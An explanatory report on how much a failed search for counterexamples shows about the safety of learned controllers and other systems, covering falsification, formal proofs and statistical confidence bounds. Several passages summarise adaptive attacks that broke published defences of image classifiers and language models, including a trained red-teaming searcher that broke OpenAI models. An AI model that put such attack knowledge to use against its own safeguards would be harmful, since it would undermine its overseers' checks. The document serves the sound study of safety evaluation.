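# What a failed search for counterexamples shows about the safety of a learned system

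## Searching for violations and finding none

In a failed search for counterexamples, engineers try to make a system break a written safety requirement and don't succeed. They run such searches on car transmissions, pacemakers and the collision-avoidance systems of fighter jets, and also on learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A single violation refutes the claim that the system always meets the requirement. If the search finds none, the system may be safe, or it may have a fault that the tests missed, and the test record looks the same either way. A test or search that ends without a counterexample is called a clean result, and people who work on safety disagree about how much to conclude from it.

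### Why engineers test learned systems

To find out when a conventional cruise control brakes, an engineer can look for the line of code that sets the braking distance. A neural network's behaviour comes instead from numerical weights, sometimes billions of them, which training adjusts together, and no single weight amounts to a rule. Researchers therefore often treat a network as a black box, supplying inputs and observing outputs without examining its internals. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a black box as a system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly.

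Small networks are an exception. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition between tools that prove properties of learned controllers. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons each acts as the cruise controller for a car following another, with its speed set to 30. The lead car suddenly slows down, and for the next five seconds the gap between the cars must be at least 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. The tool CORA computed a region containing every state the two cars can reach from a stated range of starting positions and speeds. The whole region met the distance requirement, which proves that the controller meets it from every start in the range. The computation took about 3.2 seconds.

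The same tool gave no conclusive result for a spacecraft-docking controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Simulated dockings looked stable, but the computed region grew too large over time to prove anything. Corso and colleagues wrote in 2020 that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for proofs of this kind. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues still counted very large networks among the unsolved cases, which leaves testing as the way to check them.

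### From a specification to a score

A specification, such as the cruise controller's distance rule, states precisely what the system must or must not do and can be checked on a single run. To check a run, a program uses the recorded positions and speeds to compare the gap with the safe distance at each instant. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs a gap of 10 + 1.4 × 30 = 52 metres. If the gap is ever too short, the run violates the specification, and that run, or the input that produced it, is a counterexample. Otherwise the run passes.

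A yes-or-no check gives a searcher very little to go on, because all passing runs look alike. Falsification tools, which are programs that search for counterexamples automatically, keep the margin as well:

score of a run = the smallest value, over all instants, of gap − (10 + 1.4 × own speed)

If the gap at the worst moment of a drive is 55 metres at speed 30, the score is +3. If the gap is 50 metres at that speed, the score is −2, and any run with a negative score is a counterexample. Researchers call this score the robustness of the run. They usually write specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Software can then compute the score by fixed rules. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the period, "at some time" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of two margins.

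*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The car's transmission controller is not a learned one. Each input is a list of ten numbers, seven throttle settings and three brake settings spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, a score of about +0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, which is a counterexample with a score of about −0.2. The car in the passing run also exceeded 120, but only after the 20 seconds were over, which shows that a clean result covers only what the specification covers.

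Once every run has a score, looking for a counterexample becomes a minimisation problem. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method, simulated annealing, for controllers that learned by trial and error. The tool picks a random input, runs the system and computes the score. A negative score means a violation, and the search ends. Otherwise, the tool changes the input slightly and runs the system again. It keeps the new input if the score fell, and sometimes even if the score rose, to avoid getting stuck at an input where every small change raises the score. The probability of keeping a worse input is e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the rise in the score and T is a "temperature" that the tool gradually lowers. For a rise of 0.5, the probability is about 61% at temperature 1 and under 1% at temperature 0.1. After a set number of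 changes, the tool starts again from a new random input, and it continues until it finds a violation or uses up its budget of time or runs. If the budget runs out first, the tool returns nothing, which is a clean result.

Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, call falsification sound but not complete, meaning that the violations it finds are real but it can miss faults. The score that guides the search can also mislead it when a requirement combines quantities of very different sizes. For example, engine speed, in thousands of revolutions per minute, can mask road speed.

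### Random testing and adaptive search

In random testing, an engineer draws inputs independently from one fixed, stated distribution, called the test distribution. Draws are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the probabilities for the next. If the engineer picks one drive at random and makes 3,000 slight variations of it, the variations are not independent draws, and she may learn little more from them than from the original drive.

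The failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from a specified distribution yields a violation, so it depends on the distribution. Suppose a controller fails exactly when the car ahead brakes hard on a wet road. If that happens in one of every 1,000 simulated drives and one of every 50 customer drives, the controller's failure rate is 0.1% under the test distribution and 2% under the use distribution. The use distribution, which engineers also call the operational profile, is the distribution of inputs the system meets when deployed.

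Adaptive search looks for a counterexample by using earlier results to choose each test. Simulated annealing, for example, uses the score of one run to choose the next input. A campaign is one complete adaptive search, from a fresh start until it stops. Many tools combine random and adaptive testing. Peltomäki and Porres's tool starts with a random sample. After that, it draws each new test at random with a fixed probability, and otherwise takes one from a neural network that it has trained to propose inputs with low scores.

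### Three claims that a clean result might support

People who cite a clean result may have any of three claims in mind:

1. No counterexample exists among the inputs that the specification covers.
2. The failure rate under a named distribution is below some number p.
3. A searcher of this kind, with this budget, will not find a counterexample.

For short, these are the existence claim, the rate claim and the search claim. The existence claim implies the other two. Those two don't imply the existence claim, even together, and neither implies the other.

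The existence claim needs either an argument that covers every input, such as CORA's proof for the small cruise controller, or a set of inputs small enough to test in full. Testing a sample is not enough. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes another yearly competition, in which falsification tools get ten trials of up to 1,500 runs each on every requirement. One requirement is that five simulated cars in a row must stay more than 7.5 apart. Random testing found a violation in seven of the ten trials. In each of the other three, it found none in 1,500 runs, even though the system does violate the requirement.

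The rate claim may well be true of those same cars. With a failure rate of about one in 1,250, 1,500 independent runs would produce no violations about 30% of the time, which fits three trials in ten. So the failure rate can be below 1% even though a counterexample exists. Testing the rate claim requires drawing independent samples from the distribution that the claim names and counting the violations, but it doesn't require knowing how the system works inside. Corso and colleagues treat estimating the probability of failure as a separate task from falsification, and leave formal proof out of their survey. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also covers the three kinds of method separately.

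The search claim is as much about the searcher as the system. It matters to someone worried about an attacker with similar tools, or about what the next audit will find. Evidence for it comes from repeated campaigns and from knowing how often such a search finds an existing fault (its detection probability). Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared a language model that proposes test inputs with random testing and with the best tools from the 2025 competition. On the four requirements below, the best tool was FReaK, which learns a simpler mathematical model of the system and computes the worst input for that model. The language model was allowed up to 100 runs per trial, and the other methods up to 1,500.

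| Requirement | Random testing | Language model | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed at most 120 for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 trials | 10 of 10, on the first run | 10 of 10, about 5 runs |
| Car: stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 1 of 10, after 923 runs | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, about 9 runs |
| Levitating magnet with a learned controller: settle near the target position | 10 of 10, about 39 runs | 1 of 10, after 97 runs | 10 of 10, 2 runs |
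| Steam condenser with a learned controller: keep the pressure in a narrow band | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, about 45 runs |

*Trials that found a violation, and the average number of runs those trials needed.*

Random testing found no violations of the speed requirement in 15,000 runs (ten trials of 1,500), presumably because a random draw hardly ever sets the throttle near its maximum at several consecutive points without applying the brake. This is decent evidence that the failure rate under that distribution is very low. It would have been a poor basis for the search claim, however, because the language model, whose prompt contained the words "throttle" and "speed", found a violation immediately in every trial.

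The mismatch is reversed for the magnet, where the language model found the fault less often than random testing would. Random testing needed about 39 runs on average, which puts the failure rate near 2.6%. At that rate, 100 random runs would miss the fault only about 7% of the time, but the language model missed it in nine campaigns out of ten. Anyone who treated those nine campaigns as random samples would have greatly underestimated how often the controller fails.

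*ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait, 2025) reports that FReaK found a violation of the steam condenser requirement in all ten trials, while every other tool with a result on it found none. FReaK did not enter the 2026 competition. The benchmark had not changed, but in the results Khandait and colleagues published that year, no tool found a violation. Someone who read only the 2026 results would see no violations for a controller already known to have one.

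### One case and four answers

From here on, this report uses a single invented example. A company has a learned cruise controller that is far too large for a proof like CORA's. The specification is the distance rule, under which the gap must never fall below 10 metres plus 1.4 times the car's own speed at any instant of a drive. The company simulates 3,000 drives, checks each one, and finds no violations.

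The company could have chosen the 3,000 drives at random or adaptively. In the random version, it drew all of them independently from one fixed distribution of traffic situations. In the adaptive version, a falsification tool chose each drive based on the scores of the earlier ones, and the 3,000 drives make up one campaign. The record of passes is the same in both versions.

There are four main views on what the company may now conclude. The first is that it has learned nothing about whether the controller is safe, because tests can reveal a violation but never rule one out. The second, which a statistician may give for the random version, is that the 3,000 passes put an upper limit of about one in 1,000 on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. The third is that the passes should change how strongly the company believes the controller is safe. The size of the change depends on how probable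 a clean result would be if the controller were unsafe, and the resulting belief also depends on how strongly the company believed it before the tests. The fourth is that the clean result is strong evidence of safety if 3,000 such drives would almost certainly have exposed a fault, and almost no evidence if they would probably have missed it.

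## The view that passed tests never show safety

On the most sceptical view, the cruise-controller company has learned nothing from its 3,000 passed tests about whether its controller is safe. People who hold this view still think testing is useful, since a test can expose a fault that engineers then repair, but they think only violations are informative.

### Dijkstra's multiplier

The best-known statement of the view comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He drew this conclusion from an argument about a piece of hardware.

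Dijkstra's lecture *On the reliability of programs* describes a computer at his university that multiplied pairs of 27-bit whole numbers. Each factor can take 2^27 values, so there are 2^54 possible pairs, or about 18 quadrillion. The lecture puts the machine's speed at 2^14 multiplications per second, so trying every pair would take 2^40 seconds, or roughly 35,000 years. The machine would compute only a negligible fraction of the products in its working life, but its users need every possible product to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones a program will use. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs can try a sample, but one so small that it may miss whole classes of critical cases.

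Faster hardware has made it practical to test every pair in the example, but the argument still holds for larger numbers. At a billion multiplications per second, one processor core would get through the 2^54 pairs in about seven months, and a thousand cores would need five hours. There are 2^128 pairs of 64-bit numbers, which would take the same thousand cores about 10^19 years.

Dijkstra's conclusion applied to mechanisms treated as black boxes. He proposed studying a mechanism's internal structure until one can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must too. He didn't think automatic test-case generators would solve the problem, and he would presumably have doubted today's falsification tools for the same reason.

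### Popper's swans

The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion from logic alone, without counting cases. However many white swans people have seen, wrote Popper, in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, they are not justified in concluding that all swans are white. A single black swan, on the other hand, refutes the claim. The safety claim for the cruise controller has the same form:

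for every drive d that the specification covers, score(d) ≥ 0

One drive with a score of −2 contradicts the claim that no drive scores below zero. But 3,000 drives with positive scores don't prove it, because some other drive could still score below zero.

Popper also denied that passed tests make a general claim more probable. Getting from "every case so far" to "probably every case" requires the principle that unobserved cases tend to resemble observed ones. That principle is itself a general claim about the world, and anyone who defends it by pointing to past experience is already relying on it, or on a further principle that needs the same defence. Popper therefore called a theory that has survived severe tests "corroborated", meaning only that scientists have found no reason to discard it.

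This view is hard to accept for anyone who has to decide whether to sell a car. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the philosopher Wesley Salmon's objection that corroboration concerns only past performance, so Popper's account gives no reason to expect better predictions from a well-tested theory than from an untested rival that fits the same observations. By the same reasoning, passing 3,000 difficult tests would give no reason to expect a controller to do better on the next drive than an untested one. Few engineers would agree, and with good reason, because a clean result is some evidence of safety whenever a faulty system would have been less likely to produce it. Salmon's objection doesn't undermine the difference between refuting a universal claim and verifying it, which doesn't depend on Popper's views about probability.

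### Why the problem is worse for learned systems

The company's controller has far more possible inputs than Dijkstra's multiplier. Suppose we describe a drive by the lead car's speed at ten moments, and each speed can take 100 values. That makes 10^20 possible drives. A simulator that ran 1,000 of them per second would need about three billion years to run them all.

Nor can an engineer settle many cases at once by reading the code, as she might with conventional software, and a pass at one input need not extend to the next. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Let x be how hard the lead car brakes, from 0 to 8 metres per second squared, and suppose that the score of the drive is

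score(x) = 3 − 500 × [r(x − 4) − 2r(x − 4.01) + r(x − 4.02)]

where r(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Many networks are built from neurons that apply this function r. The score is +3 almost everywhere, but just above x = 4 it drops steeply, reaches −2 at 4.01, and is back at +3 by 4.02. An engineer who tests every multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 8 runs 81 tests and gets +3 each time. The controller nevertheless violates the specification between about 4.006 and 4.014, which is a thousandth of the range. Three neurons are enough to produce this fault, and a large network may have millions.

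A passed test also covers nearby inputs if the engineer knows a limit on how quickly the score can change. In the example, the score changes by at most 500 per unit of x, so a score of +3 guarantees no violation within 3/500 = 0.006 on either side. If 667 evenly spaced tests all scored at least +3, they would prove the controller safe over the whole range. With ten such inputs instead of one, the same method would take 667^10, or about 10^28, tests. For a very large network, the engineer usually doesn't have a useful limit on the rate of change.

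### Robustness claims that fell to stronger searches

Image classifiers, networks that label pictures, have this weakness in practice. A change too small for a person to notice can change the label. In the late 2010s, researchers published many defences against such changes, citing as evidence searches that had failed to fool the defended classifier.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven worked largely by disrupting the signal that search methods follow, much as if someone had scrambled the score that guides a falsification tool. The searches then failed even though the classifiers still had the fault. Using searches designed to get around this, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and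 Madry (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, even though many of the designers knew about the earlier failures and had tried to test their own work against searches adapted to it.

Language models have a similar history. Nasr and colleagues (2025) reported that stronger adaptive searches broke most of the defences they tested, which the defences' designers had reported as strong. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) reported that a searcher trained at OpenAI reliably broke the company's models up to GPT-5.5, although OpenAI had used weaker versions of it to train its models since GPT-5.2.

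These results are good evidence that a clean result from a defence's own designers is a poor predictor of what a better searcher will find. They are weaker evidence about defences in general. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences as instructive examples, not as a random sample, and researchers are probably more likely to publish a search that breaks a defence than one that doesn't. A strict follower of Popper also can't consistently use earlier failures to argue that the next defence will fail, because Popper rejected inference from observed cases to unobserved ones.

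### The HAWK case

A recent example comes from cryptography, where confidence in a scheme called HAWK rested on a failed search. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method that lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. It is not a learned system, and its designers published every detail of it. To recover a secret key, an attacker has to solve a version of the lattice isomorphism problem, which roughly means recognising an ordinary grid of points, in hundreds of dimensions, from a disguised description. Nobody had proved that this is hard, but experts had looked for efficient methods and found none that threatened HAWK.

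In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers. HAWK survived two rounds of expert review over two years and was the only lattice-based scheme to reach the third. Even so, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a mailing-list discussion, quotes NIST as saying that HAWK's relatively novel security assumptions still needed a more complete understanding. But NIST wrote in its report on the second round that earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to the number systems HAWK uses.

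In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already described one route to an attack. They showed that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry of the lattice could recover keys much faster, which would halve the scheme's security in bits. They thought it plausible that no other simple symmetries would make a related problem easy, and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a usable symmetry. Several copies of the model worked together, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a lattice expert. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another made it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

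Straznickas and Weis's *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, the paper describing the attack, estimates that recovering a HAWK-512 key takes at most 2^108 elementary operations, down from 2^150. That is about four trillion times fewer, but still far beyond any computer. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a challenge, the number of operations fell from 2^64 to 2^38 according to Anthropic, and a single server recovered a key in a few hours. Users could restore the intended security by doubling the key size, but small keys were one of HAWK's main attractions. The designers had known of the attack since June. They withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the public announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards* (2026).

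The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Green adds that too few people have studied such problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, finds the outcome encouraging because the evaluation process worked. But it worked only because the search continued. If NIST had stopped after the second round and adopted HAWK, it would have had two years of clean results and a standard much weaker than advertised. The reviewers could also read the whole design, an advantage that testers of a large network lack.

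The same model had less success with AES, an encryption standard since 2001. Its first runs ended with the conclusion that there was nothing easy to find. Those runs had stopped too soon, because after a researcher pressed the model to look for new ideas, it made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, 200 to 800 times faster. But the full cipher remains unbroken after 25 years, so not every long record of failed attacks ends as HAWK's did.

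### Where the view holds and where it fails

The sceptical view is right that passing tests on a sample of inputs can't establish that no counterexample exists. It is also a useful warning about the claim that a searcher of a given kind and budget will find none, because people often extend that claim to searchers much stronger than the ones they used.

Passed tests can still be evidence about the failure rate. Suppose Dijkstra's multiplier gave wrong answers for one pair in a trillion. About 18,000 of its possible products would be wrong, and a few thousand random tests would almost certainly miss them all. The tests would still be evidence for the true claim that fewer than one random pair in 1,000 fails, because a multiplier that failed much more often would probably have failed during them. This is consistent with Dijkstra's "never to show their absence", because a claim about a rate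 allows for some faults. A lecture slide from the University of Washington calls his observation "accurate, but largely immaterial", on the grounds that the purpose of testing is to build confidence.

Dijkstra objected separately to claims about rates. In *A position paper on Software Reliability*, he called software reliability a "fruitless notion". He argued that mathematics can in principle settle whether a program meets its specification, but usually not whether it suits its surroundings, because people have rarely defined those surroundings formally. This is a more serious problem for the company than the famous sentence. With the random version of its tests, the company can make a precise claim about the failure rate under the distribution it wrote down, but it has no such definition of the traffic its customers will meet.

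### Checking every input in a bounded set

Testing can show the absence of faults if the set of inputs is small enough. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by trying each one. Suppose a small learned controller reads three sensors, each with 256 possible values, and chooses a braking force from the current readings alone. It has 2^24 possible inputs, about 17 million, which a computer could check in 28 minutes at 10,000 per second. If this search finds no input that leads to a forbidden braking force, no such input exists.

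That settles a rule about single decisions, but the distance rule is about whole drives. A five-second drive with ten decisions per second involves 50 sets of readings, which can form up to 2^1200 sequences. Nobody can try them all, so a proof has to cover many inputs at once.

The simplest such proof passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes r(2a − b), where a lies between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1. Then 2a − b lies between 1 and 4, and so does the neuron's output. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. It is the approach Dijkstra recommended, because it uses the system's internal structure, in this case the weights.

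The method's weakness is that the ranges tend to grow. If a later step subtracts a from itself, the true answer is 0, but subtracting a's range from itself gives anything from −1 to 1. Over many neurons and many moments of a drive, such errors can accumulate until the calculated range includes violations that the real system could never produce. CORA uses more refined shapes than simple ranges, but it still failed on the spacecraft-docking controller because of this growth.

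Even a successful proof covers only the cases it was carried out for. CORA's proof for the small cruise controller applies to a mathematical model of the two cars, and it doesn't cover drives that start outside the stated range or anything that happens after the first five seconds.

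## The view that random tests put a limit on the failure rate

A company that can't prove its controller safe on every drive can still learn how often the controller is likely to fail. In the random version of the company's tests, the controller passed all 3,000 drives. A controller that broke the distance rule on one drive in 100 would have had almost no chance of passing them all. Statisticians use this reasoning to calculate a confidence bound, an upper limit on the failure rate. The procedure they use sets the limit too low at most a stated share of the time.

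### Deriving the limit

Let p be the controller's failure rate under the test distribution. The controller passes a single drive with probability 1 − p. The drives are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

probability that n drives all pass = (1 − p)^n

At a failure rate of 1%, the probability of 3,000 passes is about one in 12 trillion. It is 0.25% at a failure rate of 0.2%, 5% at 0.1%, and 74% at 0.01%. To get a limit from these numbers, the company has to decide how improbable a clean result must be under some failure rate before it rules that rate out. The usual choice is 5%:

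(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998

The company can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the controller violates the specification on fewer than about one in 1,000 drives drawn from this distribution. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible drives, so Dijkstra's point about untested inputs doesn't weaken this claim.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This shortcut, called the "rule of three", gives a limit of 0.1% for 3,000 drives. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the limit rises to 0.15%.

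Doctors have used the rule since Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read reports of operations without complications. A surgeon with 50 uneventful operations can rule out only complication rates above about 6%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to sets of prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a language model. If none of 520 prompts succeeds, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%, and if none of 2,100 succeeds, it is 0.14%. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, so the cruise-controller company has just enough.

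A failure rate limit of 0.1% may still be too high. If customers make 20,000 drives a day, and their drives resemble the simulated ones, a failure rate at that limit would mean about 20 violations of the distance rule every day.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct limit over many uses. Among the uses that find no failures, the share of correct limits can be very different, so the result does not mean there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

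Suppose 1,000 companies each test a controller on 3,000 random drives, and each controller has a failure rate of 0.11%. About 37 companies will see no violations and report a limit of 0.1%, which is too low. The other 963 or so will see at least one violation and report a higher limit, which will be correct. The procedure therefore gives a correct limit about 96% of the time, as guaranteed, even though it is wrong for every company that saw no violations.

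If all the controllers had a failure rate of 0.01% instead, every limit would be correct. The probability that a particular controller's failure rate is below 0.1% depends on what mixture of good and bad controllers was likely before the tests, and the confidence calculation doesn't use that information. Some people consider this the method's main weakness. Its defenders reply that a regulator and a manufacturer who disagree completely about the controller can still agree on the limit.

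### Statistical model checking

The company's procedure is a simple case of statistical model checking, which means estimating the probability that a formal property holds by simulating random runs and checking each one. It has four steps:

1. The engineer writes the specification as a temporal property, a statement about how a run unfolds over time, such as the distance rule.
2. A simulator generates runs at random from a stated distribution.
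3. A program checks each run and records whether the property held.
4. A statistical formula converts the counts into an interval for the probability that the property holds, or into a decision about whether that probability exceeds some threshold.

Two early papers established the method. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) treats the problem as a choice between two hypotheses. Its procedure needs only sample runs of the system, so it works for systems too complicated to analyse directly. The user sets separate limits on the probabilities of rejecting a true claim and accepting a false one. The user also chooses a small range around the threshold where either answer is acceptable, because no practical number of runs can distinguish a probability just above the threshold from one just below it.

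The zero-failure test controls only one of these errors. It rarely accepts a controller whose failure rate is well above 0.1%, but it often rejects good ones. A controller with a failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of at least one violation in 3,000 drives. A company that wants to accept such controllers has to run more drives and allow a few violations. In Younes and Simmons's procedure, the tester instead decides after each run whether to continue, so the calculations differ from those for a fixed number of tests.

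Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, estimated the probability itself, using a number of runs fixed in advance. They tested the method on a standard puzzle in which philosophers around a table share forks and each needs two to eat. The property was that whenever a philosopher is hungry, some philosopher eventually eats. They wanted at most a one in 10 billion chance that their estimate would be off by more than 0.01, which by their formula requires about 949,000 runs. With three philosophers, this took 35 seconds, while PRISM, a tool that computes the probability from a model of every state, took 0.4 seconds. But the number of states grows quickly, reaching about 10^24 for 25 philosophers. PRISM ran out of memory at 30, whereas the sampling method handled 100 in a little over two hours because it stores only one run at a time.

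The third step can go wrong if some runs end before the program can reach a verdict. Younes (2005), in *Probabilistic Verification for "Black-Box" Systems*, gives an example of a system that reaches a state within 100 time units in about 63% of runs. An analyst wants to know whether it does so in at least 90% of runs, and has 100 recordings that all stop before time 50. The system reaches the state in 39 of them, and the other 61 are undecided. If the analyst discards the undecided recordings, the remaining 39 are all successes, and the false claim that the rate is at least 90% appears well supported.

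The cruise-controller company could make the same mistake if its simulator crashed during 30 of the 3,000 drives. The simulator might crash most often during violent manoeuvres, where violations are also most likely. The cautious choice is to count all 30 as violations, which raises the limit from 0.1% to about 1.4%.

### Choosing a formula for the limit

The calculation for zero violations is a special case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Their one-sided upper limit is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing as many violations as were observed, or fewer, is exactly 5%. If the controller had failed one of the 3,000 drives, the limit would be about 0.16% instead of 0.10%.

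Other formulas give very different answers for the same clean result. One comes from an inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959, a special case of what many writers call Hoeffding's inequality. With n tests, the probability that the observed share of violations falls below the true rate by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% gives

ε = √(ln 20 / (2 × 3000)) ≈ 0.022

so the limit is 2.2%, more than 20 times the Clopper–Pearson limit. Okamoto's inequality has to hold for every possible failure rate, including rates near 50%, where chance variation is largest. It makes no use of the fact that results vary much less when failures are rare. To reach a limit of 0.1% this way, the company would need about 1.5 million clean drives.

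The Wald interval, which many introductory textbooks teach, errs in the opposite direction. With q as the observed share of violations, the 95% interval is

q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

If q is zero, the term after the ± sign is also zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. Read literally, this means the company can be 95% confident that the controller never fails. Suppose the true failure rate is one in 10,000. The company will then see no violations 74% of the time, and each time the interval will exclude the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate at most 26% of the time.

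| Method | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Guarantee holds for every failure rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, one-sided | 0.100% | Yes |
| Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | 0.123% | Yes |
| Okamoto, one-sided | 2.2% | Yes |
| Wilson, one-sided | 0.090% | No |
| Wald | 0% | No |

*Limits after no violations in 3,000 independent drives.*

The Wilson interval, a common replacement for Wald's, gives a limit of 0.090% here, which is slightly too low, though it looks reasonable. If the true failure rate were just above 0.090%, the company would see no violations 6.7% of the time, more than the 5% it promised, and would then report a limit below the true rate.

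Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever that value is. Wilson's and several other popular methods reach that level only on average over all possible values, so they fall short of it for some values. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods in 11 statistical model checking tools. When the user fixes the number of runs, five of the eight tools that estimate probabilities this way use a sound method, and three of those five use Okamoto's, which is inefficient. When the user sets the precision instead, only two of ten tools use a sound method.

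In one example from Budde and colleagues, the average outcome depends on a rare event, and intervals from 500 runs that should have been right 95% of the time were right about 39% of the time. This is what one would expect for an event with a probability of one in 1,000, because 500 runs miss it entirely about 61% of the time. For probabilities, Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval. It needs at most 9,701 runs to estimate any probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, compared with 18,445 for Okamoto's method.

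If a company calculates 20 separate limits at 95% confidence, one of them may well be wrong, even though the formula is sound. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the limits. If the company tested ten weather conditions with 3,000 clean drives each, each limit would be allowed only a 0.5% chance of error, and the limit on the failure rate in each condition would rise from 0.10% to 0.18%.

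*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction to test learned controllers whose suppliers don't reveal how they work. One controller for a simulated four-legged robot had no safety violations in 10,000 independent runs. At 90% confidence, a single limit on its failure rate would have been 0.023%, but the correction raised it to 0.04%.

### Tests that resemble one another

The calculation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the tests are independent. Many test sets contain groups of similar cases. Someone testing a language model may write a few hundred harmful requests and then paraphrase each one several times, or submit the same prompt repeatedly because the model's answers vary. If the model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds less information than a refusal of an unrelated request.

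Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of tests in a group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. The correlation is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if they are always identical. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

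Suppose the company's 3,000 drives consisted of ten variations on each of 300 randomly chosen traffic situations, and that ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the effective sample size is 3,000/1.9, or about 1,580. The rule of three then gives a limit of 0.19%, nearly double the original 0.1%.

This is only an approximation, and Kaur warns against entering an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. A more principled approach is to model the grouping directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, which lets each traffic situation have its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With the same m and ρ, this model gives a limit of about 0.14%.

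Both calculations need a value for the correlation ρ, which can't be estimated if every drive passes, because the results don't vary. The company could estimate ρ from an earlier version that did fail. It could also avoid needing ρ by treating each situation as a single test that fails if any of its ten variations fails. With no failures in 300 independent tests, the limit is about 1%. This is much looser than the limit from 3,000 independent drives, but it holds for any value of ρ.

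Evaluators need to report what they counted, as an early AI example shows. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts had led its 2023 model Claude 2 to produce a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt is one test, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. A reader therefore can't calculate how often a user would receive a harmful response, which is what matters in use.

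### Certificates for learned controllers

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds the zero-failure test into training. The method trains a neural network to control a simulated robot on a small set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting position and any disturbances. Once the network meets the safety and performance requirements on that set, the method checks it on new, randomly drawn scenarios. If it finds violations, it adds those scenarios to the training set, trains the network further and starts a new check. If a check ends without a violation, the method certifies with 99% confidence that the network violates the requirements in at most 1% of scenarios. By the zero-failure formula, 459 runs without a violation are enough, and Curcio and colleagues report using well over 1,000.

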